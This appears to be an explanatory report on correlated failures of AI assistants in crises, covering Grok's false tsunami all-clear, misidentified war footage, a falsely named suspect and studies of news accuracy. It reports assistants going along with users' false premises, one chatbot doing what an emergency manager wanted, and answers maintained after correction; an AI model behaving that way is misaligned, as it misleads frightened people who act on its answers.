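# Correlated failures of AI assistants when millions of people share a crisis

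## What is a correlated assistant failure?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Grok, is a product that uses a large language model to answer people in conversation, often after searching the web. Some people now use assistants to find out what is happening in the world. Suppose a government agency issues a tsunami warning one evening for a long stretch of coast. The sea looks calm, and within an hour a million people ask one of five or six assistants whether the warning is real. Correct answers would quickly give them useful information, but if one widely used assistant answers that the agency has cancelled the warning, a large share of them may stay where they are. Something like this happened in July 2025, when assistants gave wrong answers about a real tsunami warning in the Pacific.

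A correlated failure occurs when many users receive wrong or harmful answers at the same time because the answers share a cause. An assistant with a million users will always make many mistakes, but these usually concern different things and have different causes. A rough test is whether fixing one thing (a stale data source, a bad rule about when to search, a single false web page) would have prevented most of the wrong answers.

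An average error rate does not show whether failures are correlated. Imagine that assistants answer the question about the warning wrongly one time in four. If each answer fails independently, about 250,000 of the million users get a wrong answer in every such crisis, give or take a thousand, and the other 750,000 can correct them. If all the failures have a single cause, everyone gets a wrong answer in one crisis out of four, and nobody does in the others. The long-run error rate is 25% in both cases. Correlation also makes double-checking less useful. Someone who consults two assistants gets two wrong answers one time in sixteen if the errors are independent, but one time in four if they are fully shared, so the second opinion adds nothing. Real assistants presumably fall between these extremes.

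A service outage also affects everyone at once, but people see the error message and turn on the radio or ask a neighbour. A wrong answer is harder to notice because it reads as fluently as a right one. Deliberate disinformation differs from a correlated failure because someone intends to mislead. AI Democracy Projects (2024), which tested AI models on election questions, distinguished faked images, videos and voices from the many small falsehoods that models produce with no bad actor involved. Disinformation can also cause a correlated failure if a propagandist plants a false story on pages that assistants retrieve.

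A correlated failure causes damage because many people act on the same error at the same time, though each conversation may be short and the error slight. By contrast, harm to one vulnerable user, such as a person whose delusion deepens over weeks of conversation, depends on that person's condition and could happen even if nobody else were online.

### How an assistant answers a question about today's events

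Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. The text stops at some date, called the knowledge cutoff, and the model has no information about anything later. Developers then train the model further on human preferences. People compare alternative answers, and the training shifts the model towards the kind they liked better. This stage shapes much of an assistant's tone, including how confident it sounds and how readily it agrees with what the user already believes, a tendency researchers call sycophancy or accommodation.

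A model's training data cannot include a warning issued this evening, so a good answer about it depends on a web search, which does not always happen. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, explains that live searches use computing resources and slow the reply, so platforms rely on automated routing systems that use the wording and context of a question to determine whether to search. The companies do not disclose how the routing works. When a search runs, the software passes pages or extracts to the model, which writes an answer from these and what it retained from training. The user sees a single reply in one voice, perhaps with links underneath.

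In January 2026, hours after the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the magazine *Wired* asked several assistants about the raid, and some got it badly wrong. ChatGPT's reply began "That didn't happen." Perplexity, which is marketed for its real-time search, rejected the premise of the question and blamed such reports on misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. *Wired* pointed to the knowledge cutoff as the cause, which for that version of ChatGPT was September 2024. The Tow Center doubted this because its staff asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the raid and got a correct answer, drawn from a web search. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in between, so the Tow Center concluded that ChatGPT was inconsistent about when it searched. Perplexity's spokesperson attributed its error to the system flagging the question as likely fraud and using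 less computation on it.

The Tow Center was reasoning from outside the companies, and two more days of headlines might have made the assistants more likely to run a search. Still, products from two companies denied the same true event within hours of it. A plausible common cause is that any system that falls back on older text classifies an extraordinary event as a hoax. If so, the fault is most likely to appear during the events that lead people to ask assistants what happened.

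A shared fault can enter at every stage. Everyone using a given model gets the same knowledge cutoff and the same gaps. A routing rule that misjudges one phrasing of a question can misjudge it for everyone who phrases it that way. Search can cause even rival companies' assistants to make the same mistake. In the first hours after an event, many people want facts and few verified facts exist (an information gap), so assistants with nothing else in common may retrieve the same wire story or the same mistaken post. Preference training can also push assistants toward the same agreeable manner if people everywhere reward it. Another shared cause lies outside the software, in users' questions, because when a rumour spreads, thousands of people build the same false premise into what they ask.

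Even in a correlated failure, users can get different answers. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, hundreds of users of the social network X asked its built-in assistant, Grok, whether an AI-generated video of a bombed airport was real. MPR News' *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* reports that Grok's replies swung between "likely shows real damage" and "likely not authentic", sometimes within minutes. Answers about elections can also differ from one user to the next, as Hsu describes in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*. This variation limits a correlated failure, since some people get the right answer, but it also makes the failure harder to detect, because no single screenshot shows what everyone read.

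### Four routes to harm on a large scale

In the simplest case, assistants that share a knowledge gap or a bad source give the same false answer to a neutral question, and a great many users come away with the same wrong belief. Assistants' denials that Maduro had been captured are an example.

Assistants that agree with their users produce a correlated failure only to the extent that the users' beliefs are already aligned, though a fast-moving rumour can align them in an afternoon. When a question already contains a fear or suspicion ("they're hiding the real death toll, aren't they?"), such an assistant goes along with it. It will therefore reassure a person who thinks the danger is exaggerated and alarm a person who thinks the government is covering it up.

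Copying between people can turn a handful of wrong answers into a widespread belief. In June 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted a photograph of National Guard troops sleeping on a floor in Los Angeles. Some people who doubted it submitted it to ChatGPT, which wrongly classed it as fake, and the claim that Newsom had shared a fake image spread quickly online. Hany Farid, a media forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, whose team authenticated the photograph, described the episode to MPR News. Most people who repeated the claim did not need to use an assistant themselves. When people copy errors from each other like this, the assistants' errors hardly have to be correlated at the outset for many people to end up with the same false belief.

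Finally, a correlated failure can arise even when every answer is true. Suppose that assistants correctly tell each driver in a threatened town that the northern road is the fastest way out. The advice is good for any one driver but bad if forty thousand follow it at once. In the same way, accurate advice could exhaust a bank's cash or a pharmacy's stock, or overload an emergency phone line. Synchronized harm is damage that arises because many people act on similar answers at the same moment. It is the reason the definition above includes harmful answers as well as wrong ones. More accurate assistants would not prevent this harm and might make it worse, since people have more reason to follow advice that is usually right.

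### How many people ask, and how many ask about news

AI assistants have a very large audience. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2, 2026, according to an OpenAI product lead cited in a Sacra company profile. That was up from more than 900 million in February, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). The count probably includes some people twice, since OpenAI has acknowledged that multiple accounts, devices and cookies can produce duplicates, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) notes. Google's chief executive gave monthly figures in the company's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), with 950 million users for the Gemini app and over a billion for AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search. AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results,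 have more than 2.5 billion monthly users, according to a Google figure cited in PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*.

A few products account for most of this use. In the United States, 49% of adults use chatbots and 24% use them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults. Among all adults, 44% use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. A fault in ChatGPT alone could affect more adults than use any other chatbot.

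News is a much smaller part of chatbot use. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), based on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, found that 10% use chatbots for news each week, up from the standard figure of 7% in June 2025. The share is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and only 1% of respondents call a chatbot their main source of news. The growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe. Press Gazette notes that use for news is not rising in Britain or the United States, so American surveys may be a poor guide to what would happen after an earthquake elsewhere.

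People use chatbots even less for breaking news. Pew Research Center's *Americans turn to news organizations, search engines and social media* found in December 2025 that 36% of American adults go first to a news organisation they prefer, 28% to a search engine, 19% to social media and just 1% to a chatbot. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* points out that the chatbot figure is smaller than the poll's margin of error.

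This is the best single piece of evidence against the opening scene being typical, at least in the United States. The scene is still possible, because one per cent of American adults is more than two and a half million people. The question also covers only where people go first, and the worrying case is often the second step, when somebody has seen an alert or a rumour and wants to check it. The Reuters Institute found that a third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a source is, and 42% ask follow-up questions.

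The 28% who start with a search engine may also see an AI answer there, since six in ten American adults read AI search summaries. Google limits this by switching off AI Overviews for certain news queries, particularly about breaking or developing stories, and showing original reporting instead. The summaries remain available for more contextual searches related to the news.

Many users have doubts about the news they get from chatbots. Among Americans who get news this way, only 24% find it easy to tell what is true, and about half at least sometimes come across news they think is inaccurate, according to a 2025 Pew Research Center survey. But in the Reuters Institute survey, 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Across the 27 markets where the institute asked about it, 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents say they always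 or often click through to the original source. That is a little under half of the users, if people report their habits accurately.

### Amplifier or steady source

Some researchers expect assistants to amplify a crisis by confirming what people already want to believe. Darren Linvill, who studies state propaganda at Clemson University, was among several who told MPR News that ideas that do this are the most potent ones AI can help spread. Ordinary inaccuracy adds to the worry. The day before the American midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong while millions of people consulted them. On this view, a crisis is the worst case because fear, rumour and a shortage of facts arrive together, and the assistant will continue the conversation for as long as the user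 does.

Some expect the opposite, that an assistant can be a calm and well-informed source for people who would otherwise have only a social media feed. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that assistants have to be compared with the alternative. A year earlier, Velez would have sent voters to an ordinary internet search, but the tools have become increasingly accurate.

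In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time on average. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, told NPR that a teacher whose students did as well with a traditional search engine "would be ecstatic". According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, chatbots may reinforce beliefs and fragment public debate, but they may also make difficult subjects accessible and show people a wider range of views.

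Both camps rely on the fact that a few systems answer a very large number of people. A correct reply to a rumour can reach a million worried users individually, in their own languages and at any hour, which no government press office can do. NPR's result supports the hopeful side, but it only partly applies to the first hour of a disaster. In one of its examples, Gemini traced a claim to a Russian disinformation campaign, which suggests that somebody had already investigated the claim and published the findings, whereas an hour after an earthquake nobody has yet done that for a new rumour. The three-quarters figure is also an average, so it could equally reflect failures scattered over many topics or assistants all failing together on the one rumour that matters that night.

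## What have chatbots told people during disasters, attacks and wars?

Most of the public evidence concerns Grok, the assistant that Elon Musk's company xAI built into X. Since March 2025 anyone on X has been able to tag Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true. Grok replies in the same public thread, where researchers can collect and check the answer. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot mostly answer in private, so outsiders learn of their mistakes only when a user shares a screenshot or a journalist runs a test.

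Complaints about Grok's answers date back to at least August 2024, when five US states asked Musk to fix the chatbot after it spread false information about the coming presidential election, according to AFP's *X's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, US officials say* (2024). The more serious cases began in the summer of 2025.

### Disasters

On July 29, 2025, after a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast, authorities issued a tsunami warning for Hawaii at 2.43 pm local time. That evening Grok repeatedly told people on X that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had cancelled it. One reply said the warning had been cancelled at 3.23 pm and that "Hawaii is safe." But waves reached the islands later that evening, and the centre did not downgrade the warning to an advisory until after 10.30 pm. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* reports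 that four minutes after this false all-clear, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way and that warnings were active for Hawaii and parts of Alaska.

Google's AI Overviews drew similar complaints about Hawaii and other places. One critic who called an overview "dangerously wrong" had forced it to appear by adding "+ai" to the search, so it is unclear how many ordinary searchers saw anything like it. Google replied that Search updates quickly from fresh web content and now showed a dedicated tsunami alert. The danger passed without major damage, and The Star reports no injuries from the errors. Still, a false all-clear before the waves arrive is about the worst mistake an assistant could make in a tsunami, because anyone who acts on it stays on low ground.

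AI assistants seem much less likely to give false reassurance about severe weather when they have access to official alerts. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) tested a Claude-based assistant by replaying real US weather alerts. The assistant gave false reassurance in about 38% of cases when it did not have access to the alerts and in none when it did.

In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias struck the Gulf Coast as a Category 3 storm, a county emergency manager published an incorrect graphic that he had made with a chatbot. It showed where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the Alabama coast. Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, heard about the graphic from a meteorologist and described the episode to Bittle (2026) in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*. According to Myers, the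 manager wanted local people to focus on the risk to the county, and the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do."

That sounds more like the chatbot going along with its user than lacking the information, although the conversation is not public. The error was also the opposite of Grok's in Hawaii, because it drew attention to a danger that the meteorology did not support. The county passed on the chatbot's answer with official authority, so it reached residents who would never consult a chatbot. Most emergency agencies forbid staff to use generative AI, but Myers and most other experts think such use is already widespread.

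### Attacks

On September 10, 2025, a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, an American right-wing activist, at a university in Utah. Authentic video of the shooting circulated on X, but Grok's account called it "a meme edit" with effects added for comedy and said Kirk was "fine and active as ever." A day after the killing, the X account of Perplexity's chatbot still said Kirk had not been shot. The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* takes the Perplexity example from NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation After Charlie Kirk Assassination* (2025) also names Google's AI as giving false or contradictory information, but an AI model wrote that summary, so it is weak evidence.

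Grok also named an innocent man, Michael Mallinson, as the killer. It described him as a registered Democrat from Utah and falsely said that CNN and the *New York Times* had identified him. Mallinson was a 77-year-old retired banker living in Toronto, who said he was shocked by thousands of posts naming him as the culprit. Grok may well have picked up his name from such posts and then made the claim more believable by citing two news organisations. The gunman was still at large, and some influencers were calling for "retribution" against the left, so the mistake could have put Mallinson in danger.

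Three months later, on December 14, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah event on Bondi Beach in Sydney. A bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrestled a gun from one of them, and news organisations verified a video of the struggle. Grok described the video as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree in a car park and suggested that it might be staged. In another answer, it said a picture of Ahmed showed an Israeli whom Hamas had held hostage for more than 700 days. It also said footage of the attack showed a cyclone that had hit the Australian coast earlier that year. According to AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting*, Grok withdrew the cyclone answer only after a user pressed it to look again.

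Another error started with a fake news site called The Daily, which credited the rescue to "Edward Crabtree", a 43-year-old IT professional who does not exist. *The Bondi Beach terror attack*, a fact-check from the European Broadcasting Union, explains that the site's web address dated from the day of the attack and that the supposed reporter's photograph changed whenever the page reloaded. The article said Crabtree left home for a walk on Saturday afternoon, but the attack happened on a Sunday.

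The Australian technology magazine Information Age traced how the false name entered Grok's replies. When a user asked for the hero's real name, Grok correctly answered that it was Ahmed. A second user then gave it the contents of the fake article, and Grok accepted the story and added that the prime minister had visited Crabtree. It then gave the false name to other people, including one asking about a children's book. Users repeatedly corrected it, and its answers gradually improved, though it occasionally repeated the error.

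Conspiracy theorists also accused one of the survivors of being a "crisis actor" who had faked his injuries. To support this, they shared an answer in which Grok labelled an authentic photograph of his bloodied face "staged" or "fake". xAI sent an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies", when AFP asked about the errors.

Other companies' models have made similar mistakes about violence in the news. In February 2026 Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, began asking Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models neutrally worded questions just before it published its own checks. Two Gemini models wrongly said that a video of people throwing objects at police vehicles was filmed in Belfast after a knife attack there. Two Gemini models and Grok also mistook footage of a gas explosion in Russia for a large fire in Belfast. Such errors could make unrest in a tense city seem worse than it is.

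### Wars

The Digital Forensic Research Lab, which studies online disinformation, examined Grok's posts about the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025. It started with about 450,000 posts in English, Arabic and Spanish from June 12 to 15, and used another language model to pick out nearly 130,000 that concerned the conflict. Almost half of these dealt with misinformation or verification. People were using Grok as a fact-checker, though xAI did not primarily intend it as one.

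DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* examines how Grok answered questions about the AI-generated video of a bombed airport. The video drew more than 6.8 million views, and the person who posted it dared others to check it with Grok. Users tagged Grok 353 times and it replied 312 times, sometimes reversing its answer within a minute. Some replies described the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, but its only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. Before X displayed a community note, a correction that other users write and rate, 31% of Grok's replies accepted that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and a further 3% accepted the damage but placed it at another airport.

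This was only partly a correlated failure, since about two-thirds of the replies before the note did not endorse the video. But anyone who wanted confirmation could pick one that did and share it.

Grok's mistakes about two photographs from Gaza that summer were more consistent. In July it told users that an Associated Press photograph of a girl seeking food, taken days earlier, showed a Yazidi girl in Syria in 2014. People repeated the claim and called for X to flag the real photograph as misinformation. In August Grok identified an AFP picture of a severely malnourished nine-year-old in Gaza City as a Yemeni child from 2018. Critics accused a French lawmaker of spreading disinformation for sharing the picture. Grok repeated the wrong answer the next day, after users had challenged it, according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*.

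ChatGPT and Perplexity denied that American forces had captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. ChatGPT also blamed the user's "confusion" on things such as "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation", the AI critic Marcus recounts in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. Columbia Journalism Review warned that confident replies like these could persuade users that they had been manipulated. Gemini, by contrast, acknowledged the attack and cited 15 sources. Claude initially balked, according to a summary of WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolas Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, though Marcus counts it among the assistants that reported the news correctly. A user could have caught ChatGPT's mistake by checking its answer against Gemini's, but Perplexity's answer would have made them more certain of the false claim.

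The United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, 2026. That day, mentions of Grok on X rose to 1.8 million from a daily average of 1.27 million, according to data that RTÉ exported from a social media monitoring tool. The count covers every subject, so the increase is only a rough guide to how many people were asking about the war. On March 5, Musk encouraged users to "fact check and ask questions about any post" with Grok.

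Some of the gravest errors concerned a strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, which killed at least 160 people, most of them children. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* documents that Grok told users genuine footage from the school showed a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan. On another occasion Grok said such footage came from Kabul in 2021. It also said photographs of the victims' freshly dug graves were from Jakarta. At the time, some X users were claiming that the strike had never happened and that the footage was propaganda, and Grok's answers appeared to support them. Later investigations by the *New York Times*, Reuters, Bellingcat and others suggest that American missiles hit the school.

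Correcting a chatbot did not always work. After Israeli strikes on Tehran, a real video showed fire running along the drainage canals of a city boulevard. Grok identified it as a 2017 wildfire beside a Los Angeles motorway. Users added community notes and supplied footage of the 2017 fire for comparison. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, also told Grok to revise its answer in light of the community note. Grok replied that it had checked again and that the clip still matched the California fire.

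AI products from three companies misidentified a video of a large fire at Glasgow's Central Station, which somebody had posted on March 8 as a burning building in Tel Aviv. Grok attributed the fire to debris from Iranian missiles and later described it as a residential fire in Tel Aviv in 2024. When Full Fact asked ChatGPT, it matched the video to footage that an Israeli outlet had supposedly posted on October 26, 2024, and supplied a street name. A Gemini model also dated the footage to October 2024. Separate models are unlikely to have invented the same month independently, so they may have drawn on a common source, perhaps a mistaken post or one of Grok's own replies, though Full Fact does not identify one.

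### What caused the errors

Most of the documented errors involve misread images. Alex Mahadevan, who directs the media literacy project MediaWise, told ASL19 that errors are normal when a model interprets blurry, cropped or fast-moving war footage. He said Grok guesses what a picture shows partly from the words of the question, rather than examining it as a human investigator would. ASL19 gives the example of an AI-generated video of missiles falling like rain. Grok told users who asked in English that it was real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel, and gave it a date, but connected it with Gaza when users asked in Arabic. Both answers were wrong. Mahadevan advises asking an assistant to describe what is visible or read any text in the picture, rather than asking "Is this real?"

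Accurate news can make this problem worse, because a search can confirm that an event occurred without confirming that a particular video shows it. During the June 2025 fighting, users asked Grok about an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. Grok said it was real, citing reports from CBS News, *Newsweek* and CNN. Those reports were genuine, and there had been strikes on the city, so the fake video was consistent with what Grok had retrieved.

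The Crabtree story shows the risk of treating an unverified page as a source. One person can publish a fake article within hours of an attack, when an assistant may have few reliable reports to check it against. False claims can also reach an assistant through posts on X. When a user asked how it handled controversial subjects, Grok answered that it looks for consensus among verified agencies but prioritises real-time data from X, including posts with high engagement. A model's description of its own workings is poor evidence, but if this one is accurate, Grok would give a rumour more weight because it was popular.

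Some answers cite sources that do not support them. The false identification of Mallinson cited CNN and the *New York Times*, and the false tsunami cancellation also cited sources incorrectly. Outsiders often cannot tell whether the model invented both the claim and the citation or repeated a rumour and attributed it to a reputable outlet. Either way, a user who sees CNN cited may assume that someone has already checked the claim.

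Reliance on old training text probably caused the Maduro denials, and it may also explain why Perplexity's account described Kirk as alive a day after the shooting. A web search supplies the missing fact once the news is out, so this error should be easier to fix than a misread image. In Full Fact's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro still called real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated even after Full Fact had published its correction.

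### When the answers were good

Chatbots gave some of their best replies when they admitted that there was no evidence. On June 13, 2025, a post seen more than four million times claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. Its author had already made the same claim as an April Fool's joke. DFRLab examined more than 170 of Grok's replies and found that it consistently answered that it could not verify the story. Many people asked Grok about the rumour within a short time, and correlation helped the public in this case because they got the same sensible answer.

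More often, Grok's answers improved because people had checked the claims. It began citing the community note on the airport video within about a minute of the note's first known appearance and cited it 67 times, though some later replies still called the video real. In the 2026 war, Grok also drew on Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service connected with ASL19. Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and investigations between February 28 and the ceasefire on April 8, including work that traced key footage to the school in Minab. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* counts three mentions of Factnameh by Grok on February 27, 147 on the first day of the war and 214 on the second. The total reached 560 by April 8, across 17 languages. Grok therefore gave both right and wrong answers about the same school strike, depending on when and how people asked.

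ASL19 has an interest in showing that Factnameh's work is useful, and a reply that mentions Factnameh may still be inaccurate. The number is also tiny compared with the 1.8 million mentions of Grok in a single day. Even so, a small fact-checking service had its findings repeated in languages it does not publish in, which would have been difficult to achieve any other way. Some fact-checkers miss this opportunity because they block the software that AI companies use to collect web pages. In a global survey cited by ASL19, 14.6% of fact-checking organisations block it, and another 22.6% do not know whether they do.

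Other assistants have given good answers too. After Maduro's capture, an AI-generated photograph of the arrest went viral. PolitiFact gave it to Gemini, which detected the invisible watermark that Google's image generator adds and identified the picture as made with Google's tool. This check works only on images that carry such a watermark. In June 2026, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots in mid-July why Ukraine had bombed it, all six rejected the premise.

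Full Fact tested chatbots before and after publishing corrections, which shows the effect of a correction more directly. Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model all accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair flight as real, then changed their answers after Full Fact debunked it. Other corrections failed or were followed by new errors. After one fact-check appeared, Grok stopped accepting a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor.

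### Is this a problem with Grok or with chatbots generally?

Grok may be worse than its competitors in a crisis. RTÉ reports that in July 2025 xAI instructed it to treat viewpoints from the media as biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Grok also draws on X, where rumours spread fast. Hammond Pearce, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that every platform has risks with factual accuracy but that Grok has more. But Stanford HAI found that in February 2026 Grok 4 answered 95.0% of multiple-choice questions about same-day news correctly, nearly level with the best Gemini model. Those questions came from published BBC reports, and answering them is much easier than judging an unexplained video in a war.

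Full Fact's list is the best evidence that the problem extends beyond Grok. It contains 33 claims that at least one model got wrong before the fact-check appeared. Products from at least two of the three companies were wrong on 15 of these claims, and products from all three were wrong on five. Sometimes their wrong answers differed. For example, Grok identified a traffic jam in Armenia as people leaving Crimea, while Gemini identified it as the Burning Man festival in Nevada. The list cannot be used to calculate an error rate because it leaves out claims that every model answered correctly, and because Full Fact chose claims that were already misleading people.

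The companies dispute how far the test reflects ordinary use. Full Fact tested the models through an interface for software developers. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and reported that its public website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them later. Full Fact's corrections were online by then. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had supplied links to social media posts rather than the images and videos themselves. This is a fair objection, because a model that cannot open a video has to guess from the text around it. But an assistant that answers confidently about a video it has not processed would also mislead a real user.

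None of these cases shows measured harm on a mass scale. The documented victims are individuals, such as Mallinson, the Bondi survivor and the French lawmaker. The large numbers in the record are counts of views, posts and mentions. The airport video's 6.8 million views, for example, measure the fake's audience, and many of those viewers may never have seen a reply from Grok. To show wider harm, researchers would have to connect the chatbots' answers with what people then did. They could, for instance, ask residents of Hawaii's coast whether they had read that the warning was over and had stayed at home because of it.

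## How often are chatbots wrong about events still unfolding?

The errors described so far are ones that somebody noticed, and nobody counted the correct answers chatbots gave at the same time. To find an error rate, an auditor has to choose a set of questions, put them all to several chatbots and mark every answer. Published error rates for questions about the news run from about 4% to 81%, and both figures come from the same study. Some chatbots are better than others, but much of the spread comes from the kind of question and what the auditor counts as an error.

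### Questions about the day's news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tested six chatbots on same-day news for 14 days in February 2026 (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). Each day they took the top stories from six regional BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, turned each service's stories for the day into 25 multiple-choice questions about details such as figures, places or quotations. The wrong options were plausible, for instance a slightly different number. The researchers put each question to all six chatbots in parallel, with web search switched on, for a total of 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers.

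The chatbots picked the right option 88.1% of the time on average, and four of them scored above 90%. The table also gives their results in Hindi, and results for four of the chatbots on a separate set of questions with a false premise (an untrue assumption built into the question).

| Chatbot | All questions, correct | Hindi, correct | False premise, correct | False premise, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
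| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 90.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 86.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 82.0% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 75.4% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.0% | 54.6% | not tested | not tested |

The scores in the first column are high compared with those on a similar test in 2022, when the best systems with web search scored about 60%. Gemini 3 Flash got about one in 22 questions wrong, and GPT-5 got about one in seven wrong. The GPT-5 result may understate ChatGPT's accuracy at the time, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 two months before the test.

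But people who ask about the news do not give the chatbot five answers to choose from. On one day in April, the researchers asked the same questions with and without the options. Without them, accuracy fell 16 to 17 percentage points, from 86.9% to about 71%. Gemini 3 Pro lost about 11 points and GPT-4o-mini about 22. The graders marked replies such as "I could not find" as wrong, so some of the drop may come from chatbots admitting that they did not know, which in an emergency is much better than a confident mistake.

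The chatbots averaged 79.3% in Hindi, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five languages, and each scored lowest in Hindi. They wrote fluent Hindi but often searched badly. When the search missed the Hindi article, it tended to return an English page on the same subject with different details. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, gives the example of a question about India's share of the world's merchant sailors. The BBC Hindi article gave the figure as 7%, but a chatbot found an English industry site and answered 10%.

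Part of the gap has other causes. BBC Hindi runs more local stories, which are hard for chatbots in any language, and the researchers sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English results. Still, chatbots from all four companies made similar wrong substitutions, so a Hindi speaker who checked one against another could get the same mistake twice. Many of the Hindi failures concerned village-level incidents and local administration, the kind of detail people need in a flood.

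Across all languages, the chatbots gave 1,497 wrong answers, and more than 70% of these were search failures. In 38.8% of the wrong answers, the chatbot found nothing relevant enough, and in 32.7% it found a page on the right subject with different details. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always read it correctly. When the researchers switched search off for the American and Canadian questions, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points.

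High scores on questions drawn from published articles are weak evidence that a chatbot will be accurate in the first hour after an explosion, when a search may find no articles about it.

### Questions with a mistake in them

For the false-premise test, the researchers altered one detail in questions about American and Canadian news and added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". The BBC article behind one question described the nine people who had died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, but the altered question asked who the six survivors were. The tempting wrong option repeated the article's description of the dead, so it listed nine people instead of six.

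Every chatbot did much worse on these questions than on the unaltered ones from the same days. Grok 4 fell from 96% to 70% and Gemini 3 Pro from 96% to 55%. GPT-5 fell from 88% to 19%, barely above the 17% expected from guessing, and it accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from somewhere between 88% and 96% to 46%.

Noticing a false premise and choosing the right answer were partly separate skills. Claude flagged 78% of the false premises but often still chose a wrong option. Grok flagged only 59% but frequently found the right facts anyway. The flag may matter more to a frightened user, because a reply that questions the premise gives the user a reason to check, even if the rest of it is wrong.

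Suzgun and colleagues interpret the result as sycophancy, in which the model accepts the user's version of events and then looks for material that fits it. Some of the errors could also come from the model overlooking the changes, which were small enough that many people would miss them too. The sample was small (100 questions per chatbot over four days, all in English), and the researchers describe the study as a probe of the chatbots' limits rather than a measure of everyday use. The finding is still directly relevant to correlated failure, because a rumour can put the same false premise into many people's questions at once.

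### Falsehoods already in circulation

NewsGuard tests chatbots on claims it already knows to be false. Each edition of its monitor uses 10 such claims from the news. NewsGuard gives the chatbots three prompts for each claim: one that is neutral, one that assumes the claim is true, and one that imitates a malicious user trying to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the 10 leading chatbots repeated false information in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

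NewsGuard attributes both changes to web search. In 2024, chatbots often cited their knowledge cutoff or refused to discuss a sensitive subject. Once they could search the web, they answered everything, but sometimes relied on propaganda sites or content farms.

NewsGuard classes every answer as a false claim, a non-response or a debunk, so its figures imply that debunks rose along with false claims, with debunks going from 51% to 65%. This fits the observation in Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) that web access and fewer refusals made chatbots more accurate for some prompts. But among the prompts that chatbots answered, the share of false replies also rose, from about 26% to 35%. Whether this counts as progress depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer, and for a tsunami warning it is much worse.

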